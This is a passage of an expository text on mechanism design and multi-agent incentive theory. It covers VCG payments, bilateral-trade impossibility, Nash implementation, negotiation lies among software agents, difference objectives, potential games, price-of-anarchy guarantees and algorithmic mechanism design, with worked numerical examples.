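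*f*(*b*) + *g*(*a*) = −min(*a*, *b*) for every pair of reports.

Adding the equations for the pairs (2, 4) and (8, 6) gives *f*(4) + *g*(2) + *f*(6) + *g*(8) = −2 − 6 = −8. Adding those for (2, 6) and (8, 4) gives the same four terms on the left but −2 − 4 = −6 on the right, so no functions *f* and *g* can satisfy all four equations.

The designer can reduce this loss by giving each agent a refund equal to a third of the second-highest report among the *other* agents. That returns 1.33 to A, 1.33 to B and 2 to C, leaving 1.33 of the original 6 to dispose of. Honest reporting is still a dominant strategy, because no agent's report affects its own refund.

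### Trade between a buyer and a seller

VCG collects more than it pays out in an auction for a slot, but pays out more than it collects in two-sided trade. Suppose one agent has an hour of server time that it would cost *c* to give up, and another agent would get *v* from it. Each knows its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The hour should change hands whenever *v* is greater than *c*. If it always does, the average gain is 1/6, counting the cases with no trade as zero.

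Under VCG, the buyer pays *c*, the cost its presence imposes on the seller. The seller receives *v*, the value the buyer would lose without the seller. The mechanism therefore loses *v* − *c* on each trade, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other mechanism can avoid a deficit if it makes every efficient trade and no agent, knowing its own figure, expects to lose by taking part. They required only that honesty be an equilibrium given the agents' beliefs, a weaker condition than Green and Laffont's. A buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*. A buyer with a slightly higher value could copy its report, trade just as often, and gain the difference in value each time. To keep it honest, the mechanism must let a buyer's expected gain rise with its value at a rate equal to the probability of trade. If a buyer with value 0 doesn't expect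 to lose, a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6. By the same reasoning, sellers must also expect to gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need at least 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider has to supply the rest.

Without outside money, some worthwhile trades must fail if agents can refuse to take part. Under the best self-financing rule here, the agents trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. This loses almost half of the efficient trades (7/16), but they are the least valuable ones, so the rule still captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. A simple procedure can achieve this, in which the buyer and seller each name a price and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. With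 *v* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.4, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they miss a gain of 0.2 because each is bargaining for a better price. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any bargaining game without outside money produces a larger average gain, unless some agents, knowing their own figures, expect to lose by taking part.

The *expected-externality mechanism*, due to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet and independently to Arrow, makes every efficient trade and balances the budget. Unlike in VCG, each agent pays for the *average* effect of its report on the others, given shared beliefs about their private information. This average doesn't depend on what the others actually report, so the designer can collect it from one agent and give it to another without giving anyone a new reason to lie. In the server example, one version has the buyer pay the seller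 (*v*² − *c*²)/2 + 1/4, whether or not they trade. If the seller is honest, a buyer that reports *r* gets the hour with probability *r*, which is worth *vr* to it on average, and pays *r*²/2 plus an amount that its report doesn't affect. Since *vr* − *r*²/2 is highest at *r* = *v*, the buyer does best by reporting honestly.

One drawback is that some agents would rather not take part. Buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with costs above about 0.59 expect to lose, by as much as 1/12 for a buyer with value 0 or a seller with cost 1. Before learning their own value or cost, however, each side expects to gain 1/12, so both would agree to the mechanism if they had to commit then. Honest reporting is also no longer a dominant strategy, and the designer needs to know the right probabilities.

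| Rule | Trades if *v* exceeds *c* by | Share of possible gains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | any amount | all | an outsider, 1/6 on average |
| Expected-externality mechanism | any amount | all | low-value buyers and high-cost sellers |
| Average of the two prices | 1/4 | 27/32 | both traders, through lost trades |
| Broker seeking the most profit | 1/2 | 1/2, half of it the broker's | both traders, through lost trades |

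The impossibility theorem assumes that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, that each can fall anywhere in its range, and that the two ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the second assumption fails. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every efficient trade. Allowing a small chance of values in between restores the theorem, but a price of 2 would still capture nearly all the gains from trade. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade also becomes possible if agents are sufficiently averse to risk or if their valuations change enough with their wealth. An earlier version of the paper cites several proofs that trade becomes almost efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The theorem therefore matters most for pairs of agents that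 have no other trading partners.

### When every equilibrium has to be acceptable

All the positive results so far establish that honest reporting is *an* equilibrium, but the agents may settle on a different one. In the VCG auction for the slot, suppose C reports 20 while A and B report 0. C gets the slot and pays nothing. A could win it only by reporting more than 20, and would then pay 20 for a slot it values at 9. No agent gains by changing only its own report, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the slot goes to the agent that values it least. Honest reporting is still a dominant strategy for A, but here it does no better than reporting 0, so A has no incentive to switch to it.

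Eric Maskin asked when a designer can ensure that every Nash equilibrium is acceptable. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, gives the example of an energy authority choosing one fuel for two consumers, one who values convenience and one who values safety. The consumers' rankings of the fuels depend on whether they care mostly about the present or the future, which both of them know but the authority doesn't.

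| | Present matters more | Future matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience-minded consumer | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Safety-minded consumer | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
| Authority's goal | oil | gas |

The authority can't find out which situation holds by asking the consumers, because the convenience-minded consumer prefers gas to oil in both situations and would always say that the future matters more, while the safety-minded consumer would always say the opposite. The authority therefore lets the convenience-minded consumer pick a row of a grid and the safety-minded consumer pick a column. From left to right, the top row offers oil and coal, and the bottom row offers nuclear and gas. If the present matters more, the safety-minded consumer does better with the left column whichever row the other picks, so the convenience-minded consumer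 chooses oil over nuclear. If the future matters more, the convenience-minded consumer does better with the bottom row whichever column the other picks, so the safety-minded consumer chooses gas over nuclear. In each situation, the only equilibrium produces the energy source the authority wants.

Maskin's condition, *monotonicity*, determines which goals allow this. If an outcome is acceptable in one situation, it must remain acceptable in any other situation where it has not fallen below any alternative that an agent used to rank no higher. A change to the example shows why this is necessary. Suppose the two situations differ only in that the convenience-minded consumer moves nuclear from fourth place to third, above coal, and the authority wants oil in the original situation and nuclear in the new one. Any mechanism that works must have an equilibrium leading to oil in the original situation.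 In the new one, gas is still the only fuel that the convenience-minded consumer prefers to oil, and if a different choice could have produced gas, the consumer would already have made it. The other consumer's ranking hasn't changed, so the choices that led to oil are still an equilibrium, and the authority can't eliminate it.

In *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), which circulated from 1977, Maskin proved that monotonicity is also sufficient with three or more agents if an outcome is acceptable whenever all agents but one rank it first. In *Nash implementation without no-veto power* (2008), Benoît and Ok showed that designers can drop this last condition if their mechanisms may use chance or offer awards.

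The usual proofs rely on a device that would be odd in a real system. In certain disputes, each agent names a whole number, and the agent with the highest number chooses the outcome. An agent can always name a higher number, so such a dispute has no stable end, and the proofs use this to rule out the bad equilibrium. Nobody knows what real agents would do in that situation. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) removed this objection for designers who can use lotteries and payments. Its mechanisms have a finite number of messages, cover equilibria in which agents choose at random, and make no payments in equilibrium. The result still depends on all the agents knowing the facts the designer lacks, which is plausible for components that monitor the same network, but not for A, B and C, who know only their own values.

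Zlotkin and Rosenschein deliberately accepted a weaker requirement. They imagined companies meeting to agree on standards for their software, and argued that a mechanism with several equilibria is good enough if the companies can agree to program their agents for the efficient one. No company would then gain by deviating alone. This argument is reasonable for agents that follow fixed programs, but it gives no assurance that agents that learn their behaviour after deployment will reach the efficient equilibrium, since nobody chooses their equilibrium in advance.

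### Negotiation without payments

Agents without money can still bargain. John Nash (1950) proposed that two agents should accept the deal that maximises the *product* of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. He derived this from four requirements: no other deal is better for both, agents in identical positions gain equally, the units used to measure each agent's gains don't affect the outcome, and removing a deal they would not have chosen doesn't change it.

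Suppose agents D and E can share six hours of processor time, worth 1 an hour to D and 2 an hour to E, and neither gets any without an agreement. If D gets *x* hours, the product of the gains is *x* × 2(6 − *x*), which is highest at *x* = 3. The total value is then 9. Giving all the time to E would produce 12, but D would not agree to that without being paid. If E could get a value of 4 elsewhere, the product would become *x*(8 − 2*x*), and D's share would fall to two hours. A better alternative improves an agent's bargaining position, so E has a reason to exaggerate the value of its alternative if only E knows it.

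Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied how software agents could exploit this. In their *task-oriented domains*, each agent has a set of tasks that it could do alone, and the agents negotiate over who does what. In one example, two agents deliver letters from a post office on a ring road of length 8 and must return there afterwards. Agent P has letters for addresses 1 unit from the post office in one direction and 3 units in the other. Agent Q has a letter for an address halfway round. Either would travel 8 alone, but one trip round the ring can deliver everything, so they toss a coin to decide who makes it, and each expects to travel 4.

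Now P hides the letter for the nearby address. It appears to need a trip of only 6, so it can refuse any deal that sends it all the way round. If the agents can only divide the letters between them, the only acceptable deal that saves travel is for Q to deliver all the declared letters. P then secretly delivers the hidden letter, travelling 2.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy was to have one agent, chosen at random, do all the declared tasks, with the odds set to maximise the product of the agents' expected gains. If P hides the letter and makes the trip with probability *p*, its declared gain is 6 − 8*p* and Q's is 8*p*, so the best value of *p* is 3/8. P then travels 8 with probability 3/8 and 2 with probability 5/8, which averages 4.25, more than the 4 it would have travelled if it had been honest.

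An agent can also invent tasks. If the invented letter doesn't exist, the lottery may require the liar to hand it over, and a large enough penalty deters the lie. A *decoy* is harder to deter because the agent can write a real letter on the spot. Suppose the decoy's address lies on P's own route but requires a detour on the joint trip that delivers all the letters. The decoy adds nothing to P's own trip but makes the joint trip look longer, which strengthens P's position.

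How task costs combine determines whether decoys can work. In a *concave* domain, adding a task to a set raises the total cost by no more than adding it to any smaller set within it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that none of these lies benefits an agent in such domains if a lottery decides which agent does all the tasks. Database queries that can share intermediate results are concave, but deliveries on a general road map are not. The theorem applies to two agents that have the same costs and can each do all the work. It also covers only expected cost, so it is of little use when the tasks have deadlines that one agent cannot meet alone.

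### When money is only an accounting unit

Dash and colleagues say that budget balance matters most in systems that have to sustain themselves without outside money, and that voluntary participation matters when nobody can force agents to take part. Neither condition has to hold when one owner runs all the agents. If the server hour passes between two of the owner's agents, the owner can create *v* − *c* credits on each trade and get all the gains from trade instead of 27/32 of them. In the slot auction, the owner can delete the 6 credits that A pays. The owner therefore loses nothing to the limits found by Green and Laffont and by Myerson and Satterthwaite.

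This works if credits are only a score that each agent's objective counts at a constant rate. If agents can save credits and spend them later, an agent that has collected many subsidies can outbid one with a more urgent job, and an agent that has run out can't bid its true value. Credits that agents can spend only inside the system may also be worthless to an agent with nothing left to buy, so the assumption of quasi-linear preferences fails. An owner who wants credits to carry over has to control how many are in circulation, which brings back much of the budget problem. If the agents' objectives ignore credits, the designer has to rely on votes again, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

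Ownership doesn't remove the other limits. The centre still has to find the best combination of bids, and messages between departments use as much bandwidth as messages between companies. The equilibrium in which C reports 20 and the others report 0 also remains possible unless the owner programs the agents to report honestly.

An owner who writes the agents' objectives can also set the VCG payoff directly as each agent's objective. A's net gain of 3 is the system's total value with A (9) minus the total without A (6). This is the difference objective, and an agent given this objective does not need to be charged.

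## Theorems on coupling agents through the objectives they are given

An owner who can program an agent to maximise its VCG payoff could also give it any other objective. In the late 1990s, Wolpert and Tumer, then at NASA, looked for objectives that work when agents learn by trial and error and nobody has a detailed model of the system. They wanted these objectives to have two properties.

An agent's local objective is *aligned* with the system objective if any change in that agent's action alone improves the local objective exactly when it improves the system objective. Wolpert and Tumer call a system *factored* when this holds for every agent. In the six-traveller network, a traveller's own travel time is not aligned with the total, because the first traveller to take the link cuts its own time from 83 to 81 but raises the total from 498 to 524.

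*Learnability* measures how easily an agent can detect the effect of its own action. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define it as the change in the agent's average reward when it switches between two actions, divided by the typical size of the fluctuations in that reward from other causes. When learnability is low, an agent can fail to find out which action is best even if its objective is perfectly aligned.

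### Why the system objective is hard to learn from

The simplest aligned objective is the system objective itself. Suppose each of 101 agents decides whether to do a task that adds 1 to the total, and chooses at random with equal probability while experimenting. The other 100 agents' choices give the total a standard deviation of 5, while a single agent's choice changes it by only 1, so the learnability is 0.2. To estimate the difference between its two actions with a standard error of about half that difference, the agent has to try each one about 200 times. With 10,000 other agents, the standard deviation grows to 50 and the number of trials to 20,000. By then the other agents will have learned too and changed their behaviour, so the results of the early trials will be out of date.

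Every router in a network would also need to know the throughput of the whole network at every step, which Wolpert and Tumer consider usually infeasible.

### Subtracting what the agent did not cause

The *difference objective* removes much of this noise. It equals the system objective minus the value it would have had if the agent had taken some fixed default action, such as doing nothing, and the other agents had acted as they did. In the task example, the other agents' contributions appear in both terms and cancel. The agent gets 1 if it does the task and 0 if it doesn't, so one trial of each action is enough to compare them.

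The difference objective is aligned because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Any change in that action therefore changes the difference objective and the system objective by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer named it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

The same argument works for any subtracted amount that depends only on the other agents, so a designer can choose the amount that removes the most noise. Consider an agent that can switch a cache on or off. Half the time, the other agents need the cached data, and having the cache on adds 6 to the total. The rest of the time, it hinders them and reduces the total by 2. Everything else in the system contributes 500 on average, with swings of 30 unrelated to the cache.

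| Agent's objective | Average with cache on | Average with cache off | Typical noise | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System objective | 502 | 500 | 30.1 | 0.07 |
| Minus the total with the cache off | 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| Minus the average of the totals with it on and off | 1 | −1 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

Tumer and Wolpert call the objective in the bottom row the *aristocrat utility*, because it compares the agent's action with its average action. They report that, under mild approximations, no other subtraction gives a higher learnability. The aristocrat utility takes more computation, since the designer has to evaluate the total for every action the agent might have taken, not just for one default. It still leaves some noise. In general, no set of objectives can be both aligned and free of noise for every agent.

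So far, the other agents have not reacted to what the agent does. Suppose instead that an agent can run a scan that subtracts 1 from the total but prompts a second agent to switch to a better method, raising the value of the second agent's work from 4 to 6. The total is 5 with the scan and 4 without it, so the scan is worth running. But if the designer removes only the scan from the subtracted term and leaves the better method in place, the scan appears to lower the total from 6 to 5, and the agent learns not to run it. To preserve alignment, the designer has to reset everything the action influenced, which Wolpert and Tumer call its *effect set*. With both agents reset, the subtracted term is 4, and the first agent's reward for running the scan is 1.

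In a large system, nobody knows the full effect set. In their routing model, Wolpert and Tumer ignored any effect of one router's decision on what other routers learned. They argue that a designer may even do better by leaving out weak effects, because each variable the designer resets no longer cancels out and so brings back some noise.

The subtracted term is easy to compute when the system objective is a known formula, because the designer can substitute the default values without working out how the system would have developed. Teams of language-model agents rarely have such a formula. Their objective is often a score for a final answer, and if one agent's message is removed, the others have to write a new answer. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains that marginal-contribution signals are attractive for such teams because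 they remove the variation due to teammates while preserving the direction in which the team should improve. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit, notes that computing these signals requires re-running the environment or approximating it with a model. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) considers the direct approach too computationally demanding for long outputs and proposes estimates that need less computation. According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), the method in that paper handles a chain of two agents by prompting the downstream agent again without the upstream agent's message.

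### The six travellers with a new objective

Suppose the six travellers are split evenly between the two old routes, and one on the right route considers moving. Without this traveller, the other five would have a total travel time of 393. The traveller tries to minimise its difference objective, which is the total for all six minus 393.

| Traveller's choice | Own travel time | Time added to the other five | Difference objective |
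|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the right route | 83 | 22 | 105 |
| Switch to the left route | 94 | 33 | 127 |
| Take the link | 81 | 50 | 131 |

The traveller does not move. If the network starts in the bad equilibrium, with a total of 552, the two travellers using the link leave it one after the other, and the total falls to 524 and then 498. The even split is the only equilibrium under this objective, and no other arrangement has a lower total.

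The travellers still use the link when it helps. With three travellers, one takes each old route and one takes the link, for a total time of 193. The total would be 205 if the designer closed the link, and 219 if each traveller minimised its own time. Unlike a toll, the difference objective adjusts by itself as traffic changes.

The 22 or 50 that the traveller adds to the others' time corresponds to a VCG payment. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari say that the version where the default is to be absent is essentially the mechanism of Theodore Groves, the G in VCG. Under both, an agent's payoff is the total minus a term that it can't influence. But in VCG a centre must find the best outcome, whereas agents with difference objectives search for a good one themselves, and the designer only has to score what they do.

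The drawback is that they may stop at an outcome that no single agent can improve, as when the two agents stay on channel B and earn 1 when they could earn 2 together on channel A.

### Potential games and the choice of a learning rule

A *potential game* has a single function, the potential, that changes by the same amount as an agent's objective whenever that agent alone changes its action. With difference objectives, the potential is the system objective. If there are finitely many actions and agents take turns improving their own objectives, the potential rises with every move, so the agents must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium.

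A potential game doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. The six travellers also play a potential game when they minimise their own times. Its potential is the sum, over all roads, of the delays each road would cause with one user, two users and so on up to its actual number. The first switch to the link lowers the potential from 432 to 430 and the second lowers it to 429, matching the gains of 2 and 1 for the travellers who switch. Total travel time still rises from 498 to 552, because the travellers' choices minimise the potential rather than the total time.

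Potential games let a designer choose the objectives and the learning rule separately, because any objectives that produce a potential game will work with any learning rule made for potential games. *An Architectural View of Game Theoretic Control* (Gopalakrishnan, 2010) builds a layered architecture on this idea, developed with Jason Marden and Adam Wierman, who supervised the thesis. The architecture resembles an hourglass, with potential games as the narrow layer. The internet has the same structure, with the Internet Protocol as the narrow layer that lets many applications run on many kinds of hardware.

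The learning rule affects which equilibrium the agents reach. Under *joint strategy fictitious play*, each agent tracks what each of its actions would have earned on average against the others' past choices. It usually plays the action with the highest average but sometimes repeats its last choice. The agents settle on an equilibrium, though possibly a bad one.

Under *log-linear learning*, one randomly selected agent at a time reconsiders its action. It chooses each option with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*u*/*T*</sup>, where *u* is what the agent would earn from that option and *T* is a "temperature" that determines how often the agent picks an inferior option. In the long run, the time the agents spend in each arrangement is proportional to *e*<sup>Φ/*T*</sup>, where Φ is the potential. As *T* approaches zero, they spend nearly all their time where the potential is highest, which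 for difference objectives is the system optimum.

In the channel example, the agents spend about 98% of their time together on channel A when *T* is 0.25, and more than 99.99% when *T* is 0.1. But if they start on channel B with *T* at 0.1, an agent will leave only about once in every 22,000 times it reconsiders. The guarantee is therefore of little use in a system whose conditions change before the agents are likely to leave B.

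An agent may also be unable to compute its objective, because a difference objective can depend on distant agents it doesn't observe. In *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, Li and Marden solve this for some problems by having each agent keep estimates of everyone's choices and exchange them with its neighbours. The agent's objective combines the system cost at those estimates with a penalty for disagreeing with neighbours. If the system cost is smooth and convex, every equilibrium is optimal as long as the communication network is connected and meets a mild condition, such as having an odd number of agents.

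Some designers also require the local objectives to add up to the system objective, a form of budget balance that difference objectives generally don't satisfy. Gopalakrishnan reports that if budget-balanced objectives are also separable across resources and always produce an equilibrium, even the best equilibrium may achieve no more than half of the optimum. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, argue that budget balance makes sense when agents share a real cost but is largely irrelevant to objectives that a designer writes.

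### Guarantees for the worst equilibrium

The *price of anarchy* is the value of the system objective at the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable value, so a ratio of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is optimal. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Designers often have to write objectives before they know exactly which agents and resources the system will contain, so theorists look for the lowest ratio over a class of problems.

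In a *covering problem*, such as sensors choosing areas to watch, each agent picks an item from its own list, and an item's value counts once no matter how many agents pick it. Suppose agent 1 can pick item A, worth 1, or item B, worth 0.99, and agent 2 can pick A or item C, worth 0.01. The best total is 1.99, with agent 1 on B and agent 2 on A. But if agent 1 is on A and agent 2 is on C, the total is 1.01, just over half the best, and neither agent can raise it by moving alone. If agent 1 moved to B, the total would fall by 0.01. If agent 2 moved to A, the total would also fall by 0.01, because C would be lost and A is already counted.

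Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, note that agents maximising the system objective in covering problems are guaranteed to get at least half of the best total, but no larger fraction is guaranteed. The same guarantee holds for the difference objective, which has the same equilibria.

A deliberately distorted objective can do better. Suppose an agent alone on an item gets the item's full value, and two agents on the same item each get half. Agent 2 prefers half of A to all of C, so it joins agent 1 on A. Agent 1's reward for A drops to 0.5, so it moves to B, and the total reaches 1.99. A second agent on A adds nothing to the system's total, but rewarding it draws agent 2 to A, which leads agent 1 to switch to B.

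Let *f* be the share of an item's value that each of two agents gets when both pick it. If at most two agents can pick the same item, Ramaswamy and colleagues proved a guarantee of 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the larger of *f* and 1 − *f*. The guarantee is highest, at 2/3, when *f* = 1/2, and falls to 1/2 when *f* is 0 or 1. Setting *f* = 0 gives the difference objective, under which agents avoid duplicates and can get stuck. Setting *f* = 1 makes agents ignore each other and crowd onto the most valuable items.

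Gairing's rule is the best one when any number of agents can share an item. It gives each agent about 0.42 of the item's value if two share it, 0.25 if three do, and less as more join. The rule guarantees 1 − 1/*e* (about 0.632) of the optimum, and no centralised algorithm can guarantee more in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

Distortion can make the best equilibrium worse. Suppose two agents can each pick either A, worth 1, or an item of their own, worth 0.49. Under the half-share rule, each prefers half of A to its own item, so both pick A in the only equilibrium.

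| Problem | Best possible total | Worst equilibrium with the difference objective | Worst equilibrium with half shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 can pick A (1) or B (0.99), agent 2 can pick A or C (0.01) | 1.99 | 1.01 | 1.99 |
| Both can pick A (1), and each has its own item (0.49) | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable when an agent's reward depends only on the item it picks and how many others picked it, and never rises as more agents join. Any such rule that guarantees more than half the optimal value at the worst equilibrium must sometimes make the optimum unstable. Gairing's rule guarantees 0.632 at both the worst and the best equilibrium. By their formulas, a compromise rule that gives each agent a third of the value when two share an item, and nothing when more do, guarantees 0.6 at the worst equilibrium and 0.75 at the best.

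The choice of objective therefore depends on the learning rule. The difference objective suits agents that have time for log-linear learning, because they can reach the best equilibrium. If agents stop at the first equilibrium they find, a distorted objective gives a better guarantee.

Extra information can remove the trade-off. In a design by Ramaswamy and colleagues, each agent compares the most valuable uncovered item on its own list with the most valuable uncovered item that could get covered if it displaced other agents. If its own is at least as valuable, the agent uses the difference objective, and otherwise it uses Gairing's rule. In the problem where agent 2 is stuck on C, it learns that displacing agent 1 could get B covered, so it joins agent 1 on A. In the problem where each agent has its own item worth 0.49, neither could get anything better covered by displacing the other, so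 they don't share A. The design guarantees 0.632 of the optimum at the worst equilibrium and the full optimum at the best.

These guarantees are for the hardest problems in each class, and typical problems may be easier. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, generated 100,000 random problems in which ten agents each chose one of two targets and had an 80% chance of success. For this class, the difference objective guarantees 0.556 of the optimum, and the objective with the best guarantee achieves 0.688. The lowest ratios in the random problems were 0.715 and 0.802 respectively. The second objective also had fewer poor results in general, although it was designed only for the worst case.

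These results apply only once the agents have reached an equilibrium. Reaching one can take a very long time in some problems, but it is fast when each agent's options have a simple structure, such as any choice of five items from a list.

### When agents cannot see or coordinate with each other

Distorted objectives depend on agents seeing which other agents can pick the same items. Suppose one agent can pick A, worth 1, or B, worth 0.99, but can't see a second agent, which can pick A or an item worth 0.01. The first agent always picks A, whatever objective the designer gives the second. The total is then at most 1.01, although 1.99 is possible if the first agent picks B and the second picks A.

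*Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) proves that if even one agent can't observe one other agent, no objective of this kind guarantees more than half of the optimum in covering problems. The difference objective guarantees half if at least one agent in every pair can observe the other. A designer who expects communication failures therefore has less reason to distort the agents' objectives.

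Covering problems have diminishing returns, but in other problems each additional agent adds more than the last. Suppose a joint project yields 1 with one agent and 4 with two, and each agent could instead do a private job worth 1. If both are doing private jobs, neither gains by starting the project alone, so they stay at 2 out of a possible 4. For *n* agents, Paccagnan and Marden showed that the best guaranteed fraction of the optimum is *n* divided by the yield with all *n* on the project, taking the yield with one agent as 1. If ten agents together would yield 100, the guarantee is 10%. Singh and Brown proved that agents that ignore each other completely achieve the same guarantee, whatever they can observe. Better local objectives can't raise it, because the agents would have to change their choices together.

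Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that can move together in groups. In covering problems, the guarantee for agents that maximise the system objective rises from 1/2 when they move alone to 1 when all of them can move together. Two agents stuck at 1.01 would move together to 1.99. Larger groups need more communication and computation, which the theorem doesn't account for.

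### Whether honesty still needs rules

Wolpert and Tumer claim that such agents need no rules to elicit honesty. This assumes, first, that the designer keeps control of every agent's objective. If six companies own the six travellers, any of them can replace the difference objective with its own traveller's time. Starting from the even split, the first company to do so sends its traveller over the link. The other five travellers are still minimising the total, so they can do no better than stay where they are and bear the extra delay. If every company does the same, the travellers are back in the bad equilibrium.

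Agents with a single owner may still gain by lying if they send each other messages. Suppose that in the earlier covering problem, agent 1 is on B and agent 2 is on A, for a total of 1.99. Agent 2 relies on agent 1 to tell it what C is worth, and agent 1 reports 2 instead of 0.01. Agent 2 then moves to C, agent 1 takes A, and the total falls to 1.01. Agent 1's difference objective nevertheless rises from 0.99 to 1, because the designer subtracts only what agent 2 achieves on its own at its current item. The objective is aligned for agent 1's choice of item but not for its choice of message, because the message works by changing what agent 2 does. Agent 1 no longer gains by lying if it has the system objective, or if the designer treats agent 2's choice as part of the message's effect set and resets it as well.

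The designer also needs to measure the system objective without relying on the agents' reports. In the slot auction, agent A's difference objective is 9 − 6 = 3. If the designer calculated it from A's report, A could report 20 and score 20 − 6 = 14. VCG doesn't have this problem, because A's actual benefit from the slot stays at 9 whatever it reports.

The remaining assumption is about training. Wolpert and Tumer state that their approach needs learning algorithms that achieve high rewards. It also needs agents that keep pursuing the same objective in situations their training didn't cover. Suppose a designer trains travellers with the difference objective, but only with one or two on the network. Taking the link is always best in such light traffic, so an agent that has learned to minimise the total earns the same rewards as one that has learned always to take the link. Six travellers of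 the second type would all take the link, and the total would be 816, which is worse than the 552 that travellers reach by minimising their own times.

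## Theorems on mechanisms that the agents run themselves

The VCG mechanism relies on a centre, but the centre's calculation may be too hard for any computer, and a network of rival companies may have no centre they all trust. Nisan and Ronen brought these problems into computer science in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001). They pointed out that designers of distributed algorithms assume every computer follows its instructions unless it is faulty or malicious, whereas a computer on the internet is more likely to do what benefits its owner.

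### Paying the owners of a route

In one example, a buyer wants to send a message across a network in which each link belongs to a different agent, and only that agent knows what it costs to carry the message over its link. Under VCG, the buyer chooses the route with the lowest reported cost. The buyer pays each owner on that route the reported cost of the cheapest route that avoids the owner's link, minus the reported cost of the other links on the chosen route.

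Suppose the cheapest route costs 5, one of its links costs 2, and the best route without that link costs 8. The rest of the route costs 3, so the link's owner gets 8 − 3 = 5. The owner would get the same payment for reporting any cost below 5, and would lose the sale by reporting a cost above 5.

The owner's profit of 3 equals what its link saves the buyer, but every other link on the route may save the buyer the same 3. If the route has three links costing 2, 2 and 1, and the only alternative avoids all of them, the owners get 5, 5 and 4. The buyer pays 14 for a route that costs 5, when the alternative would have cost 8. If the route had ten links that also cost 5 in total, the buyer would pay 35.

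With any other truthful mechanism, the buyer also overpays in some cases, by at least half the number of links times the difference in cost between the two best routes. *First-Price Path Auctions* (2005) therefore gives up dominant strategies. The owners name their prices and get what they ask. If a single agent owns the whole alternative route, the three owners lose the sale if they ask for more than 8 in total, so in equilibrium the buyer pays about 8 instead of 14. But the owners now have to guess each other's prices, and if they guess badly, the message can end up on the more expensive route.

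### When the best outcome is too hard to find

Computers can find the cheapest route quickly, but finding the best allocation of many items is much harder. If the centre uses an approximation instead, VCG payments can reward lying. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan, 2014), a survey with the same title as the earlier paper, gives an example in which two agents compete for two identical items. Each agent values one item at 1.9 and both at 3.1. The approximation rounds all values down to whole numbers before choosing an allocation, so it treats one item as worth 1 and both as worth 3.

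| Algorithm | First agent's report | Allocation | First agent's gain | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | honest | one item each | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Rounding | honest | both to one agent, who pays 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Rounding | 3 for one item, 3 for both | one item each | 0.7 | 3.8 |

The lie raises the total value as well as the liar's gain. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) explains that only this kind of lie benefits the liar in such a mechanism, because an agent's payoff still rises and falls with the total. But agents have to guess what the others will report, and bad guesses can make the outcome worse. Suppose an algorithm sells the processor slot from the earlier auction to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. With honest reports of 9, 6 and 4, B wins and pays 4. A would do better to report 5 and become the second-highest bidder.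 B would then do better to report less than 5, and so on, so even C could end up with the slot.

Nisan and Ronen proved that almost every approximation has this defect. In auctions for combinations of items, VCG payments are truthful with an approximation algorithm only if the algorithm sometimes withholds an item from the only agent that wants it. For a broad class of cost-minimisation problems, including routing, VCG payments are truthful only with approximations that can be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

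A mechanism can stay truthful by shortening the list of possible outcomes before seeing any reports and then finding the exact best outcome on the list. The usual proof still works because no report can lead to an outcome outside the list. In the two-item example, the list could contain only the allocations that give both items to one agent. The total would be 3.1 instead of 3.8, but no agent could gain by lying.

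For *n* agents and a large number of identical items, the designer can get a better list by packing the items into *n*² equal bundles. Nisan shows that the best allocation of whole bundles has at least half the value of the best allocation of single items. If the agent that gets the most items in the best allocation of single items accounts for at least half its value, giving that agent everything preserves at least half. Otherwise, the other agents account for more than half, and the designer can preserve their value by using the first agent's items to round their shares up to whole bundles. No method of this kind can guarantee more than half in polynomial time if it learns the agents' values by asking about one quantity at a time.

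Designers have more freedom when each agent wants a fixed number of items and has a single value for them. The algorithm then only has to be *monotone*, meaning a winning agent would still win if it offered more money or asked for fewer items. Each winner pays the lowest amount it could have offered and still won.

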